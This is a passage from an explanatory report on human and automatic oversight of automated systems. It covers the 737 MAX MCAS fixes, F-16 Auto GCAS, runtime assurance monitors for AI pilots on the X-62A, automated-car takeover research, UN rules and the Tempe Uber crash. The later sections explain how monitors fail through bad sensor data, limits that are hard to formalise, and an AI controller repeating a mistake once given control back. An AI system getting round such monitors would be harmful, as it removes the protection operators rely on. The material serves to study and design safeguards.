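| Strength | Repeated commands could overpower the column | Stops while the column alone can still hold the aircraft level |
| Crew's task after a false reading | Notice, trim and cut the power in time | No urgent action against MCAS |

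The sensors differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flights and by as much as 59 on the Ethiopian flight, so the comparison would have switched MCAS off every time. Comparing two sensors does not reveal which one is wrong, but MCAS can safely be switched off for the rest of the flight without that information because it matters only in rare manoeuvres. A function that the aircraft needs all the time would require a third independent source or some other way to keep working.

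When the two readings are close enough, the software uses the median of those readings and its own previous result. This stops one rapidly fluctuating sensor from having much effect.

The other changes protect the aircraft if the comparison fails. If both sensors had the same error, they would agree and MCAS could still act, but only once and only within the limit that leaves the pilot in control. MCAS still relies on a single sensor in one case, when the aircraft has detected an electrical failure in the other sensor and the software ignores it. The FAA accepted this because it considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable.

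The review also found that a rare computer fault could move the stabiliser, and a pilot would have had to correct it promptly. Boeing added a monitor in which each of the two flight control computers checks the other's trim commands. If they disagree for a total of one second, the monitor blocks the faulty computer's commands. Fighter aircraft likewise use automatic recovery for tasks that a pilot has too little time to perform.

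A false angle-of-attack reading can still make the column shake and the airspeeds disagree, so the crew have to work out which instruments to trust. Boeing made the warning that the angle-of-attack sensors disagree standard on every 737 MAX, and revised or added eight procedures. The new checklist for unreliable airspeed includes a way to find a trustworthy speed without looking up tables. The one for a runaway stabiliser now covers intermittent movement, like that caused by MCAS, and pilots must memorise its steps for controlling speed and trimming electrically to reduce the force on the column. The checklist also explains that flying more slowly makes the hand wheel easier to turn.

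The FAA also required airlines to give pilots training, including simulator practice in responding to MCAS failures, before they flew the aircraft again (Congressional Research Service, 2020). An international board judged the training acceptable after trying it with airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union. Simulator practice lets pilots feel the forces and hear the alarms that written instructions can only describe. But it prepares them best for the fault they rehearse, so they also need training in how to handle the surprise of an unfamiliar one.

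## Automatic recovery to safe limits in fighter aircraft

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) stops the pilot from flying into the ground, whereas the 737 MAX crews had to stop an automatic system that was flying them towards it. Auto GCAS leaves the flying to the pilot until it is almost too late to avoid a crash. It then takes control, steers clear of the ground and hands control back. It follows fixed rules and uses no AI, but engineers are now building similar protection around AI pilots.

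### An unconscious student over Arizona

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a recovery in May 2016. A student pilot passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A recorded voice called out "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up". The student's instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed an order to recover when the F-16 was at 12,500 feet, again at 11,000 and a third time at 9,000. At about the time of the third order, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

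The instructor had noticed and understood the danger about four seconds before the third call, but could act only by radio, and no warning could help while the student was unconscious.

Pilots who are awake also fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's product page *Auto GCAS* mentions disorientation, overload and fixation on a target as causes. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

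### How the recovery works

Auto GCAS repeats the first three of these steps throughout a flight:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
2. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain, adding a safety buffer to the height of the ground.
3. If the path clears the buffered terrain, it does nothing.
4. If the path meets the buffered terrain, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g.
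5. As soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain, it returns control to the pilot.

The system also tells the pilot when a recovery starts and ends, and records data about each one.

The F-16 version has only this one manoeuvre. Engineers can check a single manoeuvre thoroughly in advance, and pilots recognise it because they learn to recover in the same way. A system that calculated the best escape for each situation might sometimes do better. A related system that prevents collisions between aircraft chooses from nine manoeuvres.

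### Why the system waits

The designers of Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system, ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". Putting collision prevention last makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to do so, and they would then have no protection.

To decide how long the system should wait, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles. Each pilot began a recovery when the danger became uncomfortable, then rated its timing and their own anxiety. The researchers measured the "time available" before the last possible recovery, which would just scrape the ground. They chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS acts with less time available, its designers do not count the recovery as a nuisance, because an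 alert pilot would already have pulled up.

The pilot therefore has nearly all of the available time to respond, and the machine acts only when too little remains for a person to notice a warning, understand it and respond. This division also avoids the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, since the pilot flies the aircraft the whole time and normally makes the recovery too.

Pilots can interrupt an Auto GCAS recovery or start one themselves. They can also choose between a normal mode and a mode for low flying, which has smaller buffers and gives less protection. Auto GCAS will not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre.

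NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Tal Galaor, Lockheed Martin's head in Israel, said in December 2026 that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. This count comes from the manufacturer and leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent, so it cannot confirm the claim in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. But in a case like the student's, probably nothing else could have saved the pilot.

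The F-35 fighter has had the system since 2019, and Israel's F-16s will soon receive it. The US Navy will also install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

### Safe limits as a formula

An automatic system needs an exact definition of "safe". A state is safe only if the system can still avoid harm from there, given the limits of its brakes, engines or wings. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, but it is already unsafe because it can no longer stop in time.

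Engineers express this with a function *h*(*x*), where *x* is the state of the system, such as its height and speed. They choose *h* so that it is zero or positive in every safe state and negative everywhere else. For an aircraft descending towards flat ground, a simple choice is

*h* = height − *v*² ÷ (2*a*),

where *v* is the speed of descent and *a* is the strongest upward acceleration the aircraft can produce. The last term is the height it loses during a full pull-up, so *h* is the height it would have left at the bottom.

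Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second and can pull up at 40 metres per second squared. This is close to what a 5g pull provides after subtracting gravity. The aircraft loses 100² ÷ 80 = 125 metres in the pull-up, plus 100 metres for every second before the pull-up begins:

| Response | Delay | Height needed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0 seconds | 125 m |
| Automatic | 1 second | 225 m |
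| Human | 3 seconds | 425 m |

At 300 metres, an automatic system can still save the aircraft, but a person who needs three seconds to react would act too late. The faster the aircraft is descending, the more height a delay uses. The student's F-16 fell at an average of more than 270 metres per second. By the same formula, a pull-up from that speed takes over 900 metres, and each second of delay adds another 270 metres. The formula ignores the time needed to roll upright and treats the upward acceleration as constant, so a real system has to simulate the manoeuvre in more detail.

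### Limiting how fast *h* can fall

Auto GCAS waits until the last moment and then takes over completely. Software can also intervene gradually, by limiting how fast *h* may fall as it approaches zero:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*.

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes, and *γ* is a positive number that the designer chooses. The rule allows *h* to fall quickly far from the limit, but not to fall any further once it reaches zero. At each moment, the software applies the command closest to the pilot's that satisfies this rule. Engineers call a function that can support such a rule a control barrier function.

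The next table applies the rule to the same aircraft, with *γ* set to 0.5 per second. Each row assumes the aircraft is still descending at 100 metres per second when it reaches the height shown.

| Height | *h* | Fastest permitted fall in *h* | Upward acceleration required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 625 m | 500 m | 250 m/s | None |
| 325 m | 200 m | 100 m/s | None |
| 225 m | 100 m | 50 m/s | 20 m/s² |
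| 125 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | 40 m/s² |

The software starts to pull the nose up just below 325 metres and pulls harder as the ground gets closer. This is smoother than a sudden switch, but it interferes earlier, which a fighter pilot flying low might find a nuisance. With *γ* at 2, it would not start until 175 metres and would then pull up more sharply.

The rule can guarantee safety only if the aircraft always has a command that satisfies it. In this example it does, because a full pull-up stops *h* from falling. In more complex systems, finding a function with this property is usually the hardest part.

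### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS corrects a human pilot, but the same method works whoever or whatever is flying. Engineers call it runtime assurance: a monitor replaces a complex controller's command with a simpler, trusted one when the system is about to cross its safe limits. The usual design has four parts:

- The complex controller does the main job. It can be a person, a neural network or any other software.
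- The monitor checks whether the system is about to leave its safe limits.
- The backup controller always has a safe command ready, such as a roll and pull-up.
- The switch decides which command reaches the controls, and when the complex controller gets them back.

This arrangement comes from the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described in a 1995 report on industrial computing. They wanted engineers to be able to upgrade the software of a running system without making it unsafe. The new controller could run the equipment while a simpler one was available to take over. Sha explained the idea further in a 2001 article, *Using simplicity to control complexity*.

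Runtime assurance is attractive for AI because engineers can't verify a large neural network as they would a simple controller. Civil aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" only if it happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly for more than 100,000 years to test a neural network for that long. With runtime assurance, engineers instead verify the much simpler monitor, backup and switch, and don't have to repeat this work each time the network is retrained.

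Hobbs and colleagues still want some evidence that the complex controller is safe by itself. They also advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job, because the extra parts can fail and give attackers more to target.

### Machine-learning pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a heavily modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test new control software. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the Air Combat Evolution programme, in which machine-learning agents flew the X-62A in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024).

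Two safety pilots sat in the cockpit during these flights to monitor the aircraft and switch between AI agents. They could disconnect the AI without relying on it, but never had to take over. The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. Safeguards that don't depend on the AI are especially useful when its software changes this often.

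The absence of human interventions is encouraging, but 21 flights are too few to establish that interventions are rare. If they occurred in one in eight flights on average, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none in 21. The number of human interventions also doesn't measure how often automatic protection corrected the AI. Breaking Defense (2024) mentions fail-safes on the aircraft and cites DARPA's statement that the AI never violated human norms for safe flight.

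Such tests relied on other precautions besides the pilots and software. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists the precautions for a flight in which a neural network controls a wingman, an aircraft flying in formation with another. Runtime assurance prevents collisions between the two aircraft, and a safety pilot stands ready to take control. They stay within a set band of altitudes, high enough to rule out hitting the ground, and fly only in good visibility. The team tries every scenario in simulation first. These conditions give the safety pilot more time than a pilot would have in low-level combat.

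*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flight tests of the gradual kind of protection, also on the X-62A. A human pilot gave pitch and roll commands, and software based on control barrier functions blended them with those of a backup controller. The system completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The method is meant to work whatever the source of the commands, but an AI might issue rapid sequences of commands that no human pilot would try, so these flights don't replace tests with an AI in control.

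### From simulated targets to live sensors

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors in its early flights. The Air Force began to address this in April 2026. In a programme called HAVE HEAT, an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to complete 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). Earlier tests had relied more on simulated information about the target. Live data makes the test more realistic, but a real sensor can lose its target or track the wrong object.

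According to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, a parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that an AI agent had flown the X-62A through manoeuvres to evade missiles (Army Recognition, *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI*).

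D'Urso (2026) reports in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* that by July 2026 the first F-16 with a new autonomy kit, VENOM, was flying in a DARPA programme with a human on the loop. The programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, is meant to prepare AI for combat with several aircraft and incomplete information.

The Air Force expects to buy more than a thousand Collaborative Combat Aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. These aircraft have no cockpit, so nobody on board can disconnect the AI. A remote operator has only the information the aircraft transmits, and any delay in the radio link leaves less time to intervene. These aircraft will therefore depend more on automatic protection than the X-62A did.

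### When the protection fails

Runtime assurance is only as reliable as the data it uses. Suppose the altimeter of the aircraft in the earlier example reads 200 metres too high. The formula for *h* is still correct, but the automatic system uses the wrong height in it. The system starts its one-second response when the altimeter shows 225 metres, but the aircraft is really at 25 metres and hits the ground a quarter of a second later. Bad data can also endanger an aircraft that was flying safely, as false angle-of-attack readings did on the 737 MAX. Hobbs and colleagues warn that if an F-16's navigation system failed, Auto GCAS could in principle roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

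Auto GCAS monitors the systems it relies on and will not start a recovery if one of them has failed. Such monitors can check that components are still sending signals and that values fall within a reasonable range. These checks catch a dead sensor or an impossible reading more easily than a plausible false reading, such as a spoofed position a few kilometres from the true one. Blocking recovery after a detected failure also leaves the pilot without the system's protection.

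Designers can allow for small errors by widening the buffers. If the height could be wrong by up to 20 metres, they can subtract 20 metres from *h*. The guarantee then holds for errors up to that size, and the system interferes slightly earlier.

Many limits also can't be written as a formula. Height, speed and the distance to another aircraft are easy to measure, but it is much harder to write a function that is positive for a legitimate target and negative for a civilian aircraft. Runtime assurance could therefore keep a combat aircraft from hitting the ground but fail to stop its AI from attacking the wrong target. Limits on AI agents that work on computers raise the same problem, since blocking an agent's access to a folder is easier than writing code that defines a misleading email.

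Limits can also conflict, as when an aircraft might have to enter forbidden airspace to avoid hitting a hill. In one design that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the software deals with the most critical danger first, so it would avoid the hill even if that meant crossing the boundary. That priority is sensible in most places, but someone has to set it in advance.

The backup itself may be unsafe. A sudden pull-up during refuelling could cause a collision, so Auto GCAS is disabled then. A backup that has to find its own escape route is harder to verify. One solution is to simulate each proposed route before accepting it, and to keep the last route that passed in case the next one fails. Even a neural network can then serve as the backup. But the simulation must match the real aircraft, and its errors tend to grow the further ahead it predicts.

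Monitoring an AI's commands also can't help much if the fault is in the equipment that carries them out. In April 2026 a YFQ-42, a prototype Collaborative Combat Aircraft, crashed because of a fault in a newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. A new autopilot needs thorough testing even though it is conventional software, which may seem more trustworthy than a neural network.

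### Decisions that remain with people

People still have to set the limits by deciding how large the buffers should be, which danger takes priority and how much risk a mission justifies. They can do this before the flight, when they have time to consult others and test their choices in simulation. The 1995 study is a good model because the designers based the timing on what pilots did and felt in the air.

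People also have to judge whether the sensors are right, and they need independent evidence to do so. A pilot who sees a ridge where the system's map shows a valley should stop relying on Auto GCAS and climb. The pilot has to make this judgement early, because once a recovery is due, there is at most a second and a half left, which is too little time to work out which source is wrong.

The last decision is when to return control to the complex controller. Auto GCAS does this automatically as soon as the aircraft is clear of the ground, which makes sense when the pilot has made a brief mistake. It cannot land the aircraft, so a pilot who has passed out must still wake up to do so. If an AI caused the danger, however, returning control immediately may let it repeat the mistake, much as MCAS pushed the nose down again after each correction. Designers can instead keep the backup in control until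 a person has assessed the problem. This requires a backup that can fly safely for longer, for instance by circling at a safe height.

Whoever makes this decision should see the record of earlier recoveries. An AI pilot may repeatedly trigger its protection without ever crashing, but the pattern could mean that its sensors are failing or that conditions no longer match its training. Engineers should find out which before the next flight.

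## Drivers and remote staff taking over automated cars

Auto GCAS lets a trained pilot fly and takes control for a few seconds. Automated cars reverse these roles. The software drives, and a motorist with no special training has to take over when it can't continue. Companies that run driverless taxis keep staff in distant offices to help when the software can't reliably determine what to do. People often have only seconds to act in traffic, but a car can stop, unlike an airliner in flight.

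### Supervised, conditional and driverless cars

Engineers grade driving automation in levels. The Star's *UN* (2024) gives plain definitions of the three that matter here:

| Level | Who watches the road | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver | Keep watching traffic and correct the car at any moment |
| 3 | The car | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | The car | Nothing urgent, at least within a limited area |

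A Level 2 driver is on the loop. A Level 3 driver may be out of the loop until the car signals them to take over, and a Level 4 passenger has no part in driving.

Most large carmakers sell Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise. Some let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but all require them to pay attention to the road. Under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), such a system assists but does not replace the driver, who remains responsible.

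Level 3 is much rarer. Mercedes-Benz has sold its Drive Pilot system in Germany and parts of the United States, but left it out of its revised S-Class in early 2026. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, for certain roads in Beijing and Chongqing. The country is now preparing compulsory standards for Levels 3 and 4, with stronger requirements for training and informing users, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

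Level 4 cars mostly work as taxis. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs them in several US cities, and Baidu's Apollo Go runs them in China.

### How long drivers take to respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the interval from a request or critical event until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies' 520 average times for different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

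Some studies had compared two conditions directly, which shows what makes drivers slower or faster:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 s |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
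| A sound instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of a handheld device is better supported, because Zhang and colleagues found it with all three of their statistical methods. They therefore advise against letting drivers hold a device where they might have to take over urgently. Moving the arms back to the controls can take longer than noticing and understanding the request.

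People who have more time to take over use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat, so the first row does not mean that a long time budget makes drivers worse. An earlier review by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton shows the same pattern, with average takeover times of 1.14 seconds in studies that allowed 3 seconds and 3.04 seconds in studies that allowed 7. Quick responses can also be bad, since several experiments found that drivers under time pressure braked or steered dangerously hard. A carmaker that judged its system only by takeover time might favor alarms that startle people.

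Eriksson and Stanton (2017) also ran an experiment without an emergency in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*. They asked 26 people in a simulated car travelling at 70 miles per hour to take back control, with and without a distracting task. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. They were slower with the distracting task, and their times varied more. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) explains that the researchers want designers to plan for this whole range of drivers.

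Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, and an average takeover time is a poor guide to how long someone who has fallen asleep will need. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average takeover time also had a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), but they warn against using their results to set a safe time budget.

The published average takeover times are probably shorter than those on ordinary roads. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part under several conditions, and practice makes drivers faster. A motorist who has used a system for a year without a takeover request is more like a participant in the first trial than in the second. Some studies also excluded drivers who never responded. However, only five studies used a real car, and people in a simulator may respond more slowly because they feel less need to hurry.

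### An obstacle 150 metres ahead

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when its software finds an obstacle 150 metres ahead and asks the driver to take over. If the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, it needs

30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 75 metres

to stop. The driver can use up the other 75 metres before braking, which takes 2.5 seconds. Zhang and colleagues' statistical model predicts average times for particular conditions, so it is possible to work out what would happen to different drivers:

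| Driver | Takeover time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hears an urgent request while watching a fixed screen, with no traffic to consider | 2.15 s | Stops about 10 m short |
| Average of all 520 results | 2.72 s | Hits the obstacle at 32 km/h |
| As in the first row, but holding a device and with traffic to consider | 3.25 s | Hits it at 59 km/h |
| Responds after 5 seconds | 5 s | Hits it at 108 km/h |

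The calculation assumes the car holds its speed until the driver acts, then immediately brakes at full force. Drivers take a little longer to reach full braking. Steering round the obstacle might need less room, but only if the next lane is free, and checking that also takes time.

A louder alarm cannot fix this design, because the car would have to recognise the obstacle from 375 metres away to give the driver 10 seconds. If the software instead began braking half a second after detection, the car would stop with 60 metres to spare. Sudden obstacles therefore require automatic braking, for the same reason that a fighter jet needs runtime assurance near the ground. Drivers are better suited to problems that the car can warn them about early, such as the end of the stretch of road where the system works.

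### Holding the wheel without understanding the traffic

A driver who has touched the controls may still have little situation awareness. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane road. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judged their relative speeds. They stopped getting better at placing the cars once clips lasted about 7 to 12 seconds, but were still getting better at judging speed at 20 seconds. Participants were watching the road from the start of each clip and had no car to control.

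Drivers also need time to regain steady control of the car. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover to steer steadily again. The 2.72-second average is therefore when a period of weaker driving begins. That period is much easier to manage on an empty straight road than in the middle lane of heavy traffic.

Drivers can also fail to take over when they are watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had 106 people use a very reliable supervised system on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front changed lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking straight at the obstacle, apparently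 expecting the car to avoid it.

These drivers had perceived the obstacle but had not understood that they needed to act, like the participants in the navigation experiment whose understanding declined while their perception did not. A gaze-tracking camera would have classified them as attentive. Such cameras are still useful because a driver who is looking at a phone is even less likely to respond in time. But the maker of a Level 2 system can't treat the direction of the driver's eyes as proof that a safeguard is in place.

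### The UN rule for automated lane keeping

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. It calls a takeover request a "transition demand", and sets out a sequence:

1. The car asks the driver to take over and shuts off any film or game on its built-in displays.
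2. It keeps driving during the request, and may slow down.
3. If the driver has not responded, it strengthens the warning within 4 seconds.
4. At least 10 seconds after the request began, it starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", switching on its hazard lights and slowing to a stop.

The 10 seconds are therefore the minimum time the car waits for the driver to take over before it begins to stop. The road ahead may not stay clear for that long, so the car must brake or swerve by itself if a collision becomes imminent during the wait. After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, it may begin the stop immediately.

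The car must ask for a human to take over as soon as it detects an unexpected problem, such as missing lane markings. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop beforehand if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, a car that held its speed for 10 seconds would cover 361 metres. Braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared, the strongest braking the rule normally allows in this manoeuvre, would take another 163 metres, so the request would have to come at least 524 metres before the exit.

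Ten seconds is longer than nearly all the average takeover times in the research, though some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers would have needed more. If a driver doesn't take over in time, the rule requires the car to stop. It should stop where the risk is lowest, given the traffic and its own abilities, but a car that can't change lanes may have to stop in its own. Stopping in a motorway lane is a poor fallback, even if it is safer than continuing with nobody driving.

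The car also has to check that the driver can respond. It asks the driver to take over if they unfasten their seat belt or leave the seat for more than a second. It must also have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning and must request a takeover within another 15 seconds. If the driver fell asleep and the system used all the time allowed, 55 seconds could pass between the last sign of an alert driver and the start of the stop. The car must be able to drive without help for that time, which at 130 km/h means about 2 kilometres.

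The handover is the weakest part of the sequence. During a takeover request, the system is allowed to switch off once the driver holds the wheel and appears attentive, either by looking mainly at the road, looking in the mirrors or turning the head towards the driving task. A driver can meet these conditions well before the 7 to 12 seconds that people needed to work out where the surrounding cars were. The rule does prevent one common confusion by forbidding the car from switching from automated driving to continuous steering or speed assistance. After taking over, the driver is fully in charge, and only emergency aids remain active.

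### From lane keeping to a general rule

The original version of Regulation 157 took effect in January 2021 and limited these systems to 60 km/h. In 2022, the UN's vehicle forum adopted an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022)). It took effect in January 2023. A car travels 167 metres in 10 seconds at 60 km/h and more than twice as far at 130 km/h, so the amendment made the same waiting time harder for the software to handle. In September 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted further amendments on safety management and on activating the system in more than one territory, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

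A broader regulation, Regulation 185, is due to cover automated driving beyond lane keeping. In June 2026 the forum adopted matching rules under two international agreements, because countries such as the United States, Canada and China do not belong to the older one (CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). Under a United Nations notice (2026), members of the older agreement have six months from 30 July to object. Regulation 185 will take effect in early 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

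The new rules separate features that need a "fallback user", someone who must take over on request, from those that do not. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a car with a feature that needs a fallback user must check that this person is ready before handing over control, and must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition" if nobody responds. Both kinds of feature must aim to stop the car in a safe place when it leaves the conditions they were designed for, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

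Regulation 185 relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring after sale (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). This suits software that changes often and encounters situations that no test track includes. But it makes the regulator depend on the manufacturer's evidence about how real drivers respond, so manufacturers should report drivers' slowest takeover times as well as the average.

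GlobalAutoRegs summarises changes to the handover proposed by Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council. The car would reduce its control gradually as the driver took over, and could increase it again if the vehicle began to move unsafely. Before the car handed over control, drivers would have to be in a position to operate the controls and show an appropriate response. They could look around several relevant parts of the scene and still count as engaged. If time ran out, the car would have to fall back to a safe stop. These proposals fit the evidence better than a test of grip and gaze, because they treat takeover as a process that can fail partway through. However, a driver and a car that share the steering may work against each other, as the 737 MAX crews and MCAS did. Drivers would need a clear indication of how much control they have.

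### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software, and Uber had placed one employee at the wheel to watch the road and intervene. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash describes how the software failed and how poorly Uber supported this operator.

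The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting in such cases, to avoid braking suddenly for false alarms, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car only 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg and turned the wheel almost at the moment of the collision.

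The car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour. A driver who braked at 6 metres per second squared could still have stopped in time by acting within about 4 seconds of the first detection, which is longer than the average takeover time in the research. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The software had early evidence of an object ahead but did not alert the operator until it was too late. Alerts for objects near the road that the software kept reclassifying might have been rare enough to be useful, whereas alerts for every uncertain object would soon have become a nuisance.

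The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against their growing complacency. Uber used to put two people in each car but removed the second some months before the crash. A camera recorded the operators, but managers rarely watched the video. Bainbridge expected people's attention to fail during long, uneventful work like this, and to keep operators attentive Uber relied mainly on a rule against using phones.

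Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with these systems working and varied the pedestrian's movements. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The operator was therefore the only backup for a fault that Volvo's standard systems could probably have handled. After the crash, Uber returned to two operators per car, monitored their attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

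### Remote staff who advise the car

A driverless taxi can't hand control to its passenger, who may be a child, drunk or asleep. It can ask for remote help instead. A British paper for the UN working group, which GlobalAutoRegs describes, divides this help into four kinds:

- Remote termination disables the automated driving feature until someone lifts the order.
- Remote fleet management means observing the cars without driving them.
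- Remote assistance gives a car information while it continues to drive itself.
- Remote driving puts a person elsewhere in control of the steering and speed.

Waymo relies mainly on remote assistance. When a car's software has low confidence about something, such as whether a lane is closed, the car sends a question to a remote worker, who can see its camera images and a model of its surroundings. The worker answers or suggests a path. The software then checks whether the car can follow the advice safely, and it continues to control the braking and steering.

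This division of work gives the car and the remote operator the tasks each has time for. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 7.5 metres during a quarter-second connection delay, so a remote driver would always be reacting to an old picture. Someone who only has to say whether a police officer is waving the car through can take much longer. However, the car needs to wait in a safe position, and a stopped taxi may be safe for its passenger but block an ambulance.

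The remote worker usually sees the scene through the car's own cameras, so they can interpret the evidence for themselves but have no independent source of it. If dirt on a lens hides a cyclist from the software, it may hide the cyclist from the worker too. A phone call from the passenger or a message from the fire service would add information the car does not have.

### How many people a fleet needs

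The average number of remote staff who are busy at once is

number of cars × time per request ÷ time between requests from one car.

Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and each request takes a remote operator 30 seconds. The average number of operators busy at once is 1,000 × 30 ÷ 7,200, or about 4. If the cars ask every five minutes instead, the average is 1,000 × 30 ÷ 300, or 100.

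Even in quiet conditions, four or five people would be too few, because requests do not arrive at regular intervals. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that they arrive at random and vary in length, gives these results for the two-hour case:

| Staff on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 22 seconds |
| 8 | 7% | Under 1 second |

Eight people would therefore answer requests quickly on a normal day. If each car then began sending a request every five minutes, up to 1,000 requests would arrive in the first five minutes, and the eight people could answer only 80.

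Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 people working without a pause could answer one from each car about every 21 minutes. The actual length and frequency of requests may be quite different, but a fleet with this ratio depends on most cars needing no help most of the time.

### The San Francisco power cut

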